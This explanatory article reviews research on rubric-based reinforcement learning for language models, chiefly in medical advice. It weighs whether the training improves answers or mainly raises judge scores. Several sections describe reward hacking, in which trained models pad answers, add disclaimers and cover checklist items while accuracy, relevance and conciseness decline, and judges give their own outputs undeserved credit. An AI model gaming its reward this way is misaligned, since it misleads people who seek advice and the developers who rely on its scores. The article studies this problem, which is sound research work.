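# Whether rubric-trained models give better advice or only better-sounding advice

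## How a rubric becomes a training reward, and what "better advice" can mean

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on questions that have no answer key. A second language model grades each answer against a rubric, a written checklist specific to the question, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Researchers have tried the method mainly in medicine, science and research planning, and mostly on open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small compared with the commercial systems most people use. The training raises scores fairly reliably, but researchers disagree about whether the advice also gets better or only gets longer, fuller and closer to what the grading model scores highly.

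People already act on such advice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a figure of over 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT health questions in early 2026.

### Why advice needs a rubric at all

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a number for it (the reward), and is adjusted slightly to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rubrics as Rewards* that most real-world questions have no comparable check. A reply to a patient, for example, has to be true, complete, relevant and safe. Two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common, and an entirely true reply can still leave out the one thing the patient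 needed to know.

One common workaround is to train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. This requires many human comparisons, and Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to depend too heavily on length, formatting and the quirks of the people who made the comparisons. Another workaround is to have a language model mark each answer out of ten, but this doesn't explain what the mark is based on.

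A rubric divides the grading of an answer into separate criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces rubrics to educational testing and distinguishes them from a single overall mark by three features: the criteria are written in plain language, they have an explicit structure, and a grader can check each one separately. The most fine-grained criterion is a single statement that is either true or false of the answer. A maths problem with a known solution is then the limiting case, a rubric with exactly one criterion.

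Good rubrics are expensive. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, that physicians needed 8 to 16 hours to write each case, and that 2,500 cases with their rubrics cost about 1.6 million yuan. Training needs far more questions than that, so another language model usually writes the rubrics, often from a reference answer. In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, 3 for showing the arithmetic, and so on down to 2 points for explaining what the blood values mean. The figure of 150 comes from the reference answer. If that answer were wrong, the rubric would be wrong too, and training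 would push the model towards the error.

### One training step

Each training step begins by giving the model a question without the rubric. The model writes several answers, which differ slightly because sampling involves chance. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question; *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies rubric training in medicine, science, dialogue and writing, sampled eight.

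The training judge, the model whose grades supply the reward, then grades each answer against the rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes the instructions for one such judge. The judge receives the conversation and one criterion, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. To pass, an answer must meet every part of the criterion, but it does not have to include the criterion's examples. If a criterion mentions side effects "such as" nausea and constipation, an answer that mentions only cramps still passes.

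The verdicts now become one number. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the judge marks criterion $i$ as met and 0 if not, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that criterion. The usual reward, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sets it out, is

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Training maximises the coverage score, the weighted share of the rubric that an answer covers. The score is the total points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights and limited to the range 0 to 1. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer that commits the fault loses points.

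*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a company's evaluation of its own medical assistant, includes a case that shows how negative weights affect a score. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant's answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't say to call for help. It earned 7 points and lost 10, for a total of −3 out of a possible 25, which clipping raises to 0.

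*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The haemophilia answer would then score 7 out of 35, or 0.20. This formula is the same sum with a constant added and a different divisor, so the two formulas rank the answers to a given question identically, except where clipping ties several bad answers at zero. Under either formula, an error that no criterion covers does not lower the score.

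The last part of the step is the update. Most of this work uses an algorithm by the name of GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It takes the rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$ of the $G$ answers to one question and computes for each answer an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

An answer that scores above its group's average gets a positive advantage, and the update makes its words more likely; a score below the average gives a negative advantage and makes them less likely. Because the advantage is relative to the group, the update still favors the least poor answer when all eight are poor. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from the question.

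Then the cycle repeats with new questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran 300 steps, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question, so a judge had to grade 153,600 answers, criterion by criterion. That is too many for a panel of doctors, so the judge is a model. Mahmoud and colleagues note that cost often leads developers to use a weak one.

### A feverish newborn

In an invented example, a parent writes that their newborn has a fever and asks what to do. A fever in the first weeks of life needs urgent medical assessment, so the rubric gives most weight to recommending one and to naming the signs that warrant an ambulance. It also gives some points for advice on ordinary home care.

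| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get the baby seen urgently | 10 | met | missed |
| Explains when to call emergency services | 10 | met | met |
| Explains how to use a thermometer | 5 | missed | met |
| Advises on fluids | 5 | missed | met |
| Advises on clothing | 5 | missed | met |
| **Score** | 35 | 20/35 = 0.57 | 25/35 = 0.71 |

Most doctors would rather the parent read Answer A, but Answer B scores higher. If these two made up the whole group, the average score would be 0.64, and the update would make answers like B more likely and answers like A less likely. The size of the gap would not matter, because in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation scales narrow and wide gaps to the same value.

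The weights are defensible, since the referral already counts for twice as much as the thermometer. The referral is outweighed because it is worth 10 points and three smaller criteria add up to 15. The rubric's writer could fix this by giving the referral more than 15 points, or by adding a 10-point penalty for omitting it, which would lower B's score to 15/35, or 0.43. The haemophilia rubric has a penalty like this. But the writer, usually a language model, has to anticipate the problem for every question.

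An answer meeting all five criteria would score 1.0 and beat both A and B, so the sum does not force a choice between the referral and the thermometer. The example shows only that the reward permits the trade. Whether a model drifts towards A, B or the complete answer therefore depends on which it can produce reliably.

### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubric training comes from HealthBench, a test of how well language models handle health conversations, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations. Some are a single message and others run several turns, but all end with a user message that the model has to answer. The users are laypeople in some and health professionals in others. Zheng and colleagues, who compare HealthBench with their own benchmark, report that models generated most of the conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain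 48,562 criteria in all, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the clipped sum given above. Ravichandran and colleagues describe two ways of breaking down the results. The first groups conversations into seven themes by what they test, including emergency referrals, seeking missing context and choosing the right depth of response, while the second groups criteria into five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and instruction following.

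A language model, GPT-4.1, does the grading. OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. This is only limited reassurance, because both rates ranged from 55 to 75 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the 60,896 individual physician judgments that OpenAI released and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases overall and 25.8 per cent of those involving emergency referrals. Very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. They tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagree about the ones in between.

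Those judgments concern the 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians validated and which apply across many conversations. HealthBench Consensus is the subset of 3,671 conversations to which at least one positively weighted consensus criterion applies. Its criteria tend to focus on the decision that matters for the user, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly and early. In one example, a clinician reported that the oxygen level of a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis was falling fast. The assistant suggested a drug regimen and supportive measures but did not put an emergency referral up front. It got no credit for the referral and full marks for relevance, for a score of 0.5. So even with the consensus criteria, simply adding up the points can give half credit to an answer that misses the emergency. Their advantage is that there are few of them, so an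 answer has few other points to earn.

*GAPS* (2025) does not accept the physicians' criteria in HealthBench as a standard of correctness. It objects that the criteria aren't formally linked to graded medical evidence and that HealthBench gives no reason for weighting some more than others. It proposes a rival benchmark with criteria drawn from clinical guidelines.

### Grading rubric training with rubrics

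If a model trains on one collection of rubrics and then scores higher on HealthBench, HealthBench is only a partly independent test of that model. Its questions are new and physicians wrote its criteria, but the test and the training still have much in common.

A model that has learned to mention more things will score higher under any rubric that mostly checks whether the answer mentions something, even if the additions bury the main point. HealthBench has some defence against this in its penalties and its theme on response depth. Still, better advice and well-aimed padding would both be expected to raise the score, so a higher score isn't enough to distinguish them.

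The training reward and the evaluation often share a judge as well. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both, so anything it scores too generously would raise both the reward and the evaluation score. In some runs, they took the training questions from HealthBench and held out 1,000 other HealthBench conversations for the test.

Judges can be biased even when the criteria are yes-or-no. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models grade one another on tasks where a program could check the answers. When an answer failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50 per cent more likely to mark the criterion as met if the answer was its own. On HealthBench, the same bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, and it affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than criteria about accuracy. No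 program can check HealthBench's criteria, so the study compared each judge's grades with a majority vote of five of the judges being tested, the largest from each model family. Since every family had a vote, the majority grades shared some of the bias, and the measured effect is probably too small. The finding applies to rubric training only indirectly, because a model trained on thousands of answers graded by GPT-4o-mini is still a different model from GPT-4o-mini. The study did not test whether a judge favours models trained on its grades as it favours models from its own family.

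Some faults are missing from both rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked HealthBench scores while they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on other medical rubrics. With a weak training judge, the score rose and then lost a quarter of its gain. With a strong training judge, it rose until the end of training. Yet judges that compared the answers without a rubric preferred the model as it was before rubric training. HealthBench was much less sensitive to faults that rubrics do not list than to a training judge that gave undeserved credit.

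The danger is reward hacking, where training raises the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. A second rubric can expose some of this, but exposing the rest requires a test that differs from the training in more than its questions.

### Four senses of "better"

An answer can be better in at least four ways, and the studies do not all measure the same one.

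"Better advice" can mean advice that meets more of the rubric's criteria. This coverage score is the easiest measure to obtain and the least directly tied to the patient's outcome. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write answers to 285 of their cases, and other physicians found that these answers met 34 per cent of the criteria on average. Frontier models met between 40 and 52 per cent on the whole benchmark. The comparison is rough, because a model graded the models and more than half of the physicians in the calibration pool were residents. Few people would conclude from it that the models are better doctors. People writing for a real patient leave things out, and every omission lowers the coverage score.

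An answer can also meet many criteria but miss the most important ones. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested three leading models on five hard clinical scenarios. The models met 80 to 90 per cent of the criteria that clinicians had weighted as trivial, but 32 to 42 per cent of those weighted as critical. These figures are preliminary because there were only five scenarios and ten trivial criteria, and one obstetric case accounts for most of the critical criteria that all three models missed. They also describe finished commercial models, so they do not show the effect of rubric training.

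A reader may simply prefer one answer to another. Researchers measure this with a rubric-free comparison, in which a person or a model picks the better of two answers without seeing the checklist, or with blinded expert review, in which specialists choose without knowing which model wrote each answer. Preference can reflect anything the rubric omits, including whether the answer is clear and gets to the point. It can also reflect charm and apparent thoroughness, so a worried parent might well prefer Answer B.

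Better advice can also mean more correct advice. A known-answer test, such as a multiple-choice exam in medicine or science, scores the model against fixed answers, so style doesn't affect the score. But it is a poor measure of advice, which usually fails by leaving something out. Answer B, for example, need not contain any false statements. A faulty rubric can also make correctness and coverage conflict. One sample question printed by Gunjal and colleagues asks about "immulcifiers", a word that does not exist (it presumably stands for emulsifiers), and the rubric awards 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. An answer that only objected to the word would be right to do so but would lose those points.

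Finally, advice can lead to better decisions. The decision outcome is what the person did after reading the answer and how it turned out. In the invented case, it is whether the baby got to a doctor in time. No property of the text guarantees a good outcome. An answer can contain the referral, satisfy the judge and please an expert who reads to the end, but still fail a parent who stopped at the third paragraph. Measuring the outcome requires an experiment with people, which is slow and expensive, so most studies of rubric training use one of the other measures.

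Researchers hold three different views of what rubric training does. Gunjal and colleagues hold that it improves advice, because a checklist teaches a model what a good answer contains and the gains carry over to tests that use no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues hold that scores can rise without answers getting better, and that much of their models' gain was in completeness, at the expense of accuracy, relevance and concision. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the outcome largely to how the reward is built, and argues that regrouping the same criteria, so that meeting minor ones cannot make up for failing a critical one, undoes part of the damage.

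## The view that rubric training improves the advice

The case for rubric training starts from the fact that checking an answer is often easier than writing one. A judge that could not work out a dose of sodium bicarbonate can still check whether an answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents. The rubric holds the medical knowledge, so someone has to supply it only once per question, and a fairly cheap model can then grade thousands of attempts.

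Separate criteria also make scores depend less on overall impressions. Confident prose and tidy headings can sway a judge that marks a whole answer out of ten, but they matter little when the judge is checking whether the answer tells a parent to get a baby seen urgently. A developer who distrusts a score can look up the verdict on each criterion, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only the score.

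Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics make model judges more accurate. They took about 3,000 HealthBench questions with clinician-approved answers and had a model write a worse version of each answer. Judges of several sizes then rated both versions from 1 to 10. When given a rubric, judges of every size more often rated the approved answer higher, and the smaller judges improved most.

This test was easy for rubrics, though. The suggested ways to make an answer worse were to remove warnings, drop details, add subtle errors and replace specific advice with generalities. A checklist is useful for catching most of these. The suggestions did not include burying the main point under extra material, the fault that critics of rubric training worry about most.

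How well a judge model checks criteria also depends on its size, though a mid-sized judge does about as well as a very large one. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from the Qwen3 family of open models with GPT-4.1 on 11,446 verdicts about HealthBench criteria. The judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with GPT-4.1 on 76.4 per cent of them, the one with 32 billion on 87.6 per cent and the one with 235 billion on 87.9 per cent.

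### Training with and without a rubric

The main experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) used two sets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. Half of the medical questions ask for a diagnosis. The science questions cover the subjects of GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

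GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, mostly with a reference answer. Each rubric has 7.5 criteria on average, and each criterion has one of four labels: "essential" for a fact or safety check the answer must include, "important" for key reasoning, "optional" for a useful extra, and "pitfall" for a common mistake.

Gunjal and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several different rewards, all from the same training judge.

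| Reward | What the judge sees besides question and answer | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | nothing | one mark from 1 to 10 |
| Reference rating | a reference answer | one mark from 1 to 10 |
| Generic rubric | the same four criteria for every question | a verdict on each criterion |
| Explicit rubric | criteria written for the question | a verdict on each criterion |
| Implicit rubric | criteria written for the question | one mark from 1 to 10 |

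With the explicit rubric, a formula adds up the verdicts, weighting an essential criterion at 1.0, an avoided pitfall at 0.9, an important criterion at 0.7 and an optional one at 0.3. With the implicit rubric, the judge weighs the criteria itself.

The implicit rubric did best overall. Its headline gains, up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, come from comparing it with training on direct ratings from the same judge, not with the starting model. The gains are relative, so a 31 per cent gain would lift a score of 20 to about 26. The direct rating is the weaker of the two rating baselines, and the implicit rubric's advantage over the other, the reference rating, was small. Both kinds of question-specific rubric also beat the starting model. The generic rubric did poorly, which supports the claim that the criteria have to fit the question.

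The runs that used HealthBench for both training and testing help separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Direct rating gave a score of 23.9 per cent. The score rose to 31.7 when the judge had a reference answer, and to 32.0 when it instead had a rubric that a model had written without one. A rubric written with a reference answer gave 35.9. So the rubric and the reference answer each added about 8 points alone, and 12 together. The paper describes even its weakest rubric variant as significantly better than the reference rating, but the gap is 0.3 points.

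Training with physician-written rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 34.8, slightly lower than training with the best model-written ones. Developers could therefore save money by using model-written rubrics, provided that HealthBench measures what physicians add.

Other results are harder to interpret. Training on the essential criteria alone gave a score of 34.9, against 37.2 for the full rubric. Gunjal and colleagues take this to mean that a richer set of criteria teaches the model more, but a test that mostly measures coverage would favor the full rubric anyway. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged at 37.2, so the parts of the rubric meant to prioritize what matters most did not visibly improve the score.

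The success of the implicit rubric also weakens one argument for the method. If the judge returns a single mark, there are no separate verdicts to look up, and the judge's general impression can influence the score again. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit scoring is easier to interpret but has weights that are hard to tune.

A judge that scores each criterion separately can also be wrong. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes two answers to a question about a neutron dose rate. The judge passed both on all seven criteria, one of which required a final value of 2.14 millirem per hour. One answer gave that value, but the other got the unit wrong, multiplied by 3,600 and gave 7,690. Anyone who compared the verdicts with the answer would spot the mistake, but nobody does this for the tens of thousands of answers in a training run.

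### Gains on tests with known answers

If rubric training taught a model only to sound better, its scores on multiple-choice exams should not rise. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is therefore the most informative result in *Rubrics as Rewards*, although it is small. For a model that had scored 35 per cent, a relative gain of 7 per cent would be about two and a half percentage points, or five questions. Gunjal and colleagues averaged the scores from ten runs with the options shuffled, which removes some of the noise.

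The rubrics can also contain the correct option. The instructions to the rubric writer give "Identifies (A)" as an example criterion for multiple-choice questions, and recommend an essential criterion for the final answer. Part of the reward on such questions is therefore a check of correctness, much as in mathematics. Supporters can fairly reply that a rubric is supposed to reward correctness. But the evidence then comes from questions that have a correct answer, and people often seek advice on questions that don't have one.

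*ConRub-Med* reports a much larger gain. Zhu and colleagues had three commercial models write criteria for 5,166 questions, 70 per cent of them from Gunjal and colleagues' medical set. A fourth model kept only the criteria on which all three agreed. Two medical experts, who did not know where the criteria came from, then compared criteria for only 17 of the questions. They rated 99.3 per cent of the agreed criteria as clinically relevant, against about 86 per cent of those from a single model.

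The reward also distinguishes omissions from errors. A correct point earns 1, a missing point 0 and a wrong point −1. If a rubric has three points, yes-or-no verdicts give 2/3 to an answer that gets two right and one wrong, and 1/3 to an answer that gets one right and omits the other two. With the three-way verdict, both score 1/3 because the first answer's error cancels its extra correct point. When all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, a judge compares them in pairs, and the model learns from the comparisons in which the judge picks the same winner whichever answer comes first.

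Zhu and colleagues trained two models this way, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. HealthBench-Hard, a set of especially difficult HealthBench conversations, is the only test in the table that uses a rubric. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions, and the others are multiple-choice exams or similar tests with fixed answers.

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 32B before | 32B after |
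|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 6.3 | 39.0 | 9.5 | 33.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.0 | 59.4 | 56.3 | 61.1 |
| DiagnosisArena | 40.7 | 44.2 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| MedMCQA | 57.5 | 59.1 | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 78.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| MedXpertQA | 16.6 | 17.0 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| PubMedQA | 76.4 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | 87.3 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

The 4B model gained 17.41 points on GPQA-Diamond, or about 34 questions. Better presentation cannot explain this gain. But the training was mostly medical, and on the five medical exams the 4B model gained only 0.4 points on average and the 32B model lost 0.6. Zhu and colleagues report a 5.8-point rise in the 4B model's medical average, but 5.4 of those points come from HealthBench-Hard.

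Tests of individual components partly support crediting the GPQA-Diamond gain to the rubrics. The 4B model scored between 48 and 49 per cent with yes-or-no scoring and criteria from a single model. It reached 58.1 with the agreed criteria, on the same questions and with the same amount of training. Most of the gain therefore came before Zhu and colleagues added the three-way verdict, which lowered the score to 55.9, and the pairwise comparisons, which raised it to 59.4.

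Another run used the agreed criteria and the three-way verdict but fed the pairwise comparisons into a separate training objective, and it reached only 45.2. The gain with the same rubrics was therefore 3 points or 17, depending on the rest of the training. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test a reward without a rubric, such as a direct rating, so their results can't show how much the model would have gained from reinforcement learning on these questions with some other reward.

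They also trained each version only once, and there are signs that results vary a good deal between runs. The pairwise comparisons affected only 0.58 per cent of the groups of answers, yet the IFEval score was 30 points higher with them than without them. Unless those few groups had a very large effect, much of the difference is due to chance.

### Where the gains are uneven

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a steadier measurement because it repeated each training run with three random seeds. It trained a separate model for each field from the same starting model. At 4B parameters, standard rubric training in science raised the score on GPQA-Diamond from 41.1 to 44.7, but the same training in medicine lowered the score on MedQA, a medical exam, from 65.2 to 62.6. At 8B, the GPQA-Diamond score rose from 42.9 to 49.8 and the MedQA score barely changed, at 68.9 against 69.0.

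A supporter could point out that rubric training preserved exam scores better than fine-tuning the same models to imitate ready-made answers, on both exams and at both sizes. Imitation lowered all four scores, taking GPQA-Diamond down to 36.0 and 31.0. The MedQA loss at 4B may come from how the reward combines the criteria, because the regrouped rubrics in the same paper kept the score at 65.1.

GPQA-Diamond scores rose in all of these experiments, while medical exam scores stayed roughly level or fell. One possible reason is that GPQA-Diamond questions take several steps to work out, whereas medical exams rely more on recall. Learning to write out more of its reasoning would then help a model on GPQA-Diamond but would not give it the facts it lacks for the medical exams. None of these studies tested this explanation. If it is right, some of the extra length in rubric-trained answers is useful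 reasoning, and length and substance are harder to separate than either side suggests.

The exam results show that rubric training changes more than presentation, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes medical advice more correct.

### Rubrics that clinicians have checked

Exams are a poor test of whether an answer suits the person who asked, and on this point supporters rely on better rubrics. Lyu and colleagues collected 7,034 real medical questions, each with two answers from different models. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, and they were unanimous for only 55.2 per cent of the questions. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric to fit the majority choice. One physician then revised the draft and another audited it, and they repeated these steps until both agreed.

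The work involved 111 physicians and cost about $15,000. It took 632 hours, or a little over five minutes per question. Each ClinConsensus case took hours, though revising a draft is quicker than writing a case and its rubric from scratch.

Training a 4B model on the unrevised draft rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 40.6 to 46.9, and training on the physicians' revised versions raised it to 51.0. On HealthBench-Hard, the drafts accounted for most of the improvement, raising the score from 5.2 to 21.2, compared with 22.9 for the revised rubrics. Lyu and colleagues also used LLMEval-Med, a test that combines expert checklists with a model judge. Training on the drafts left the model's reasoning score at 39.2, while training on the revised rubrics raised it to 46.1. The drafts led to a higher score on safety and ethics, 85.3 against 81.7.

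Lyu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly improves helpfulness and safety and does little for reasoning. This may slightly understate the effect on reasoning, where the revised rubrics added 6.9 points. But a model graded every one of these tests, and *ClinAlign* includes no exam with fixed answers that could confirm the gain.

Scores usually levelled off within 20 training steps, or at most about 1,300 questions at a batch size of 64. This seems too few to teach the model much medicine, but enough to teach it a general way of answering. The same training on medical questions raised the model's score for creative writing on Arena-Hard, an automatic test of open-ended answers, from 13.2 to 55.3. Lyu and colleagues attribute such transfer to better habits, such as keeping track of what the user wants and organising the advice. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a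 sceptic's view that a medical checklist can't teach creative writing and that the model has learned to produce what automatic judges score highly.

Some evidence favors the view that rubric training improves the advice itself. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the patient's data, and had a model select those that applied to each question. They then tested the trained models on physicians' rubrics for individual cases, including those in CSEDB, a benchmark from a different source that focuses on safety and effectiveness. Training on the general criteria led to better scores on these rubrics than training on generic or model-written ones, and the answers did not get longer. This makes it less likely that the models had only learned to match one benchmark's wording or to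 write more. Yang and colleagues warn that stock phrases and excessive disclaimers could still earn undeserved credit.

### Judges that work without a rubric

A judge without the checklist can't reward an answer merely for matching it. *MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) scored small medical models on HealthBench with three different graders. Its reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice questions and used no rubrics, so it can't show whether the measured gains from rubric training depend on the judge. It does show that a large rise on HealthBench is possible without any rubric in the reward. Training first on a larger medical model's answers and then on exam questions raised one 1.5B model's score from 7 to 58.

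*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, October 2026) used rubrics in training and judges without a rubric afterwards. The researchers trained a 1.7B model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, including whether the query kept the question's meaning and key names. The reward combined the rubric score with a mechanical measure of whether the search found passages containing the answer.

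Bansal and colleagues compared this with training on the mechanical measure alone. Adding the rubric raised the share of questions for which the top three passages contained the answer from 71.9 to 74.0 per cent. A separate model, unchanged by the training, then wrote answers from those passages. Two judges from different model families, neither used in training, rated the answers from 1 to 10 without seeing the rubric. Both gave higher ratings when the rubric had been part of the reward. The average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose from 0.743 to 0.755, which is about a tenth of a point on the original scale.

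The gain is small but hard to dismiss as style, because the trained model didn't write the answers and could improve them only by finding better passages. But the study provides little evidence about advice, because the trained model had no opportunity to pad an answer or make it sound more authoritative, the questions tested general knowledge, and the judges were given the correct answers.

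## The view that rubric training mostly improves the score

In most rubric training, unlike in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the model that earns the reward also writes the answer and can add anything to it up to the length limit. Sceptics think the model mostly learns to add material.

They argue that someone writing a rubric for the feverish newborn can fairly quickly list what a good answer should contain, but could never list everything that might spoil it, such as a wrong dose, an invented statistic, false reassurance, three paragraphs on teething, or a referral that comes after all of these. The writer includes only the few faults that come to mind. Under such a rubric, an extra sentence gains points if it happens to meet a criterion and rarely loses any if it is useless or false, so a model that can't see the rubric scores best by saying everything that might be on it.

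*RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes a way to make model-written rubrics more robust, reports the same weakness. Such rubrics can omit an essential criterion or define it only partly. In one example, a poor answer gets full reward because the rubric lacks a factual check. Bansal and colleagues, whose results favor rubrics, concede that a higher rubric score is not evidence of improvement, because training is bound to raise it.

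Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, make the fullest case for this view. Three of the six authors had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, so the criticism comes from within the field.

### A mistaken judge or an incomplete rubric

A mistaken judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't. With an incomplete rubric, an answer can be bad even when the judge gets every verdict right, because no criterion covers what is wrong with it. In the sodium bicarbonate question, a judge that accepts 15 milliequivalents when the criterion requires about 150 is mistaken. If the answer gives 150 but recommends a dangerously fast infusion, and no criterion covers infusion speed, the rubric is incomplete.

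A better judge fixes only the first problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score $J$ as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's combined biases (towards long answers, for instance) and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking is then growth in $B$ during training. If the bias and the noise were zero, the score would equal the real quality, so the equation has no term for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues treat an incomplete rubric as a separate source of reward hacking, because even a perfect judge would only report how much of the rubric an answer covers.

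Two comparisons separated the two problems. In one, stronger judges scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in score had to come from the training judge. A weak training judge gave a lot of undeserved credit, and a strong one gave much less. In the other, the strong judges worked without the rubric.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

The main test started with Qwen2.5-7B, as *Rubrics as Rewards* did, and trained it on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a large public collection of model-written rubrics. The training judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model whose verdicts matched those of a panel of frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92 per cent of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 questions.

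The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. Of the 432 questions left after excluding ties, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304, and the reverse happened on only 8.

In the rubric-free comparison, the judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. Mahmoud and colleagues later repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions with the same trained model.

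| Dimension | Starting model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges rated the trained model lower overall, by between 0.74 and 1.39 points. They noticed that its answers were more complete, even without a checklist to prompt them, but didn't think this made up for its other weaknesses.

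The results in science were milder. After training with the strong judge, the overall rating fell by 0.31, and the trained model won 37.6 per cent of rubric-free comparisons with its starting model. With a weak training judge, the rating fell by 1.65 in science and 2.26 in medicine. A strong judge therefore prevents more than half of the damage in both fields. When developers use a weak judge, its mistakes are a larger problem than the incomplete rubric, which remains a problem even with a strong judge.

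### Criteria that reward presence

To explain the remainder, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. Presence-based criteria, which are met when the answer contains something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, carry 90.2 per cent of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which are met when the answer is free of something such as errors or invented details, carry 8.6 per cent. The remaining 1.1 per cent fit neither group. The first three rows below concern facts, and the last two are the absence-based criteria.

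| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight (%) | Met before training (%) | Met after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Style and communication | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Nothing from a list of things to avoid | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |

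After training, the model met 42.5 per cent of the presence-based criteria, up from 27.6, and 49.6 per cent of the absence-based criteria, down from 51.6. Disclaimers increased most, unsurprisingly, since a line about consulting a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Yet the rubric-free judges rated the answers slightly less safe than before training.

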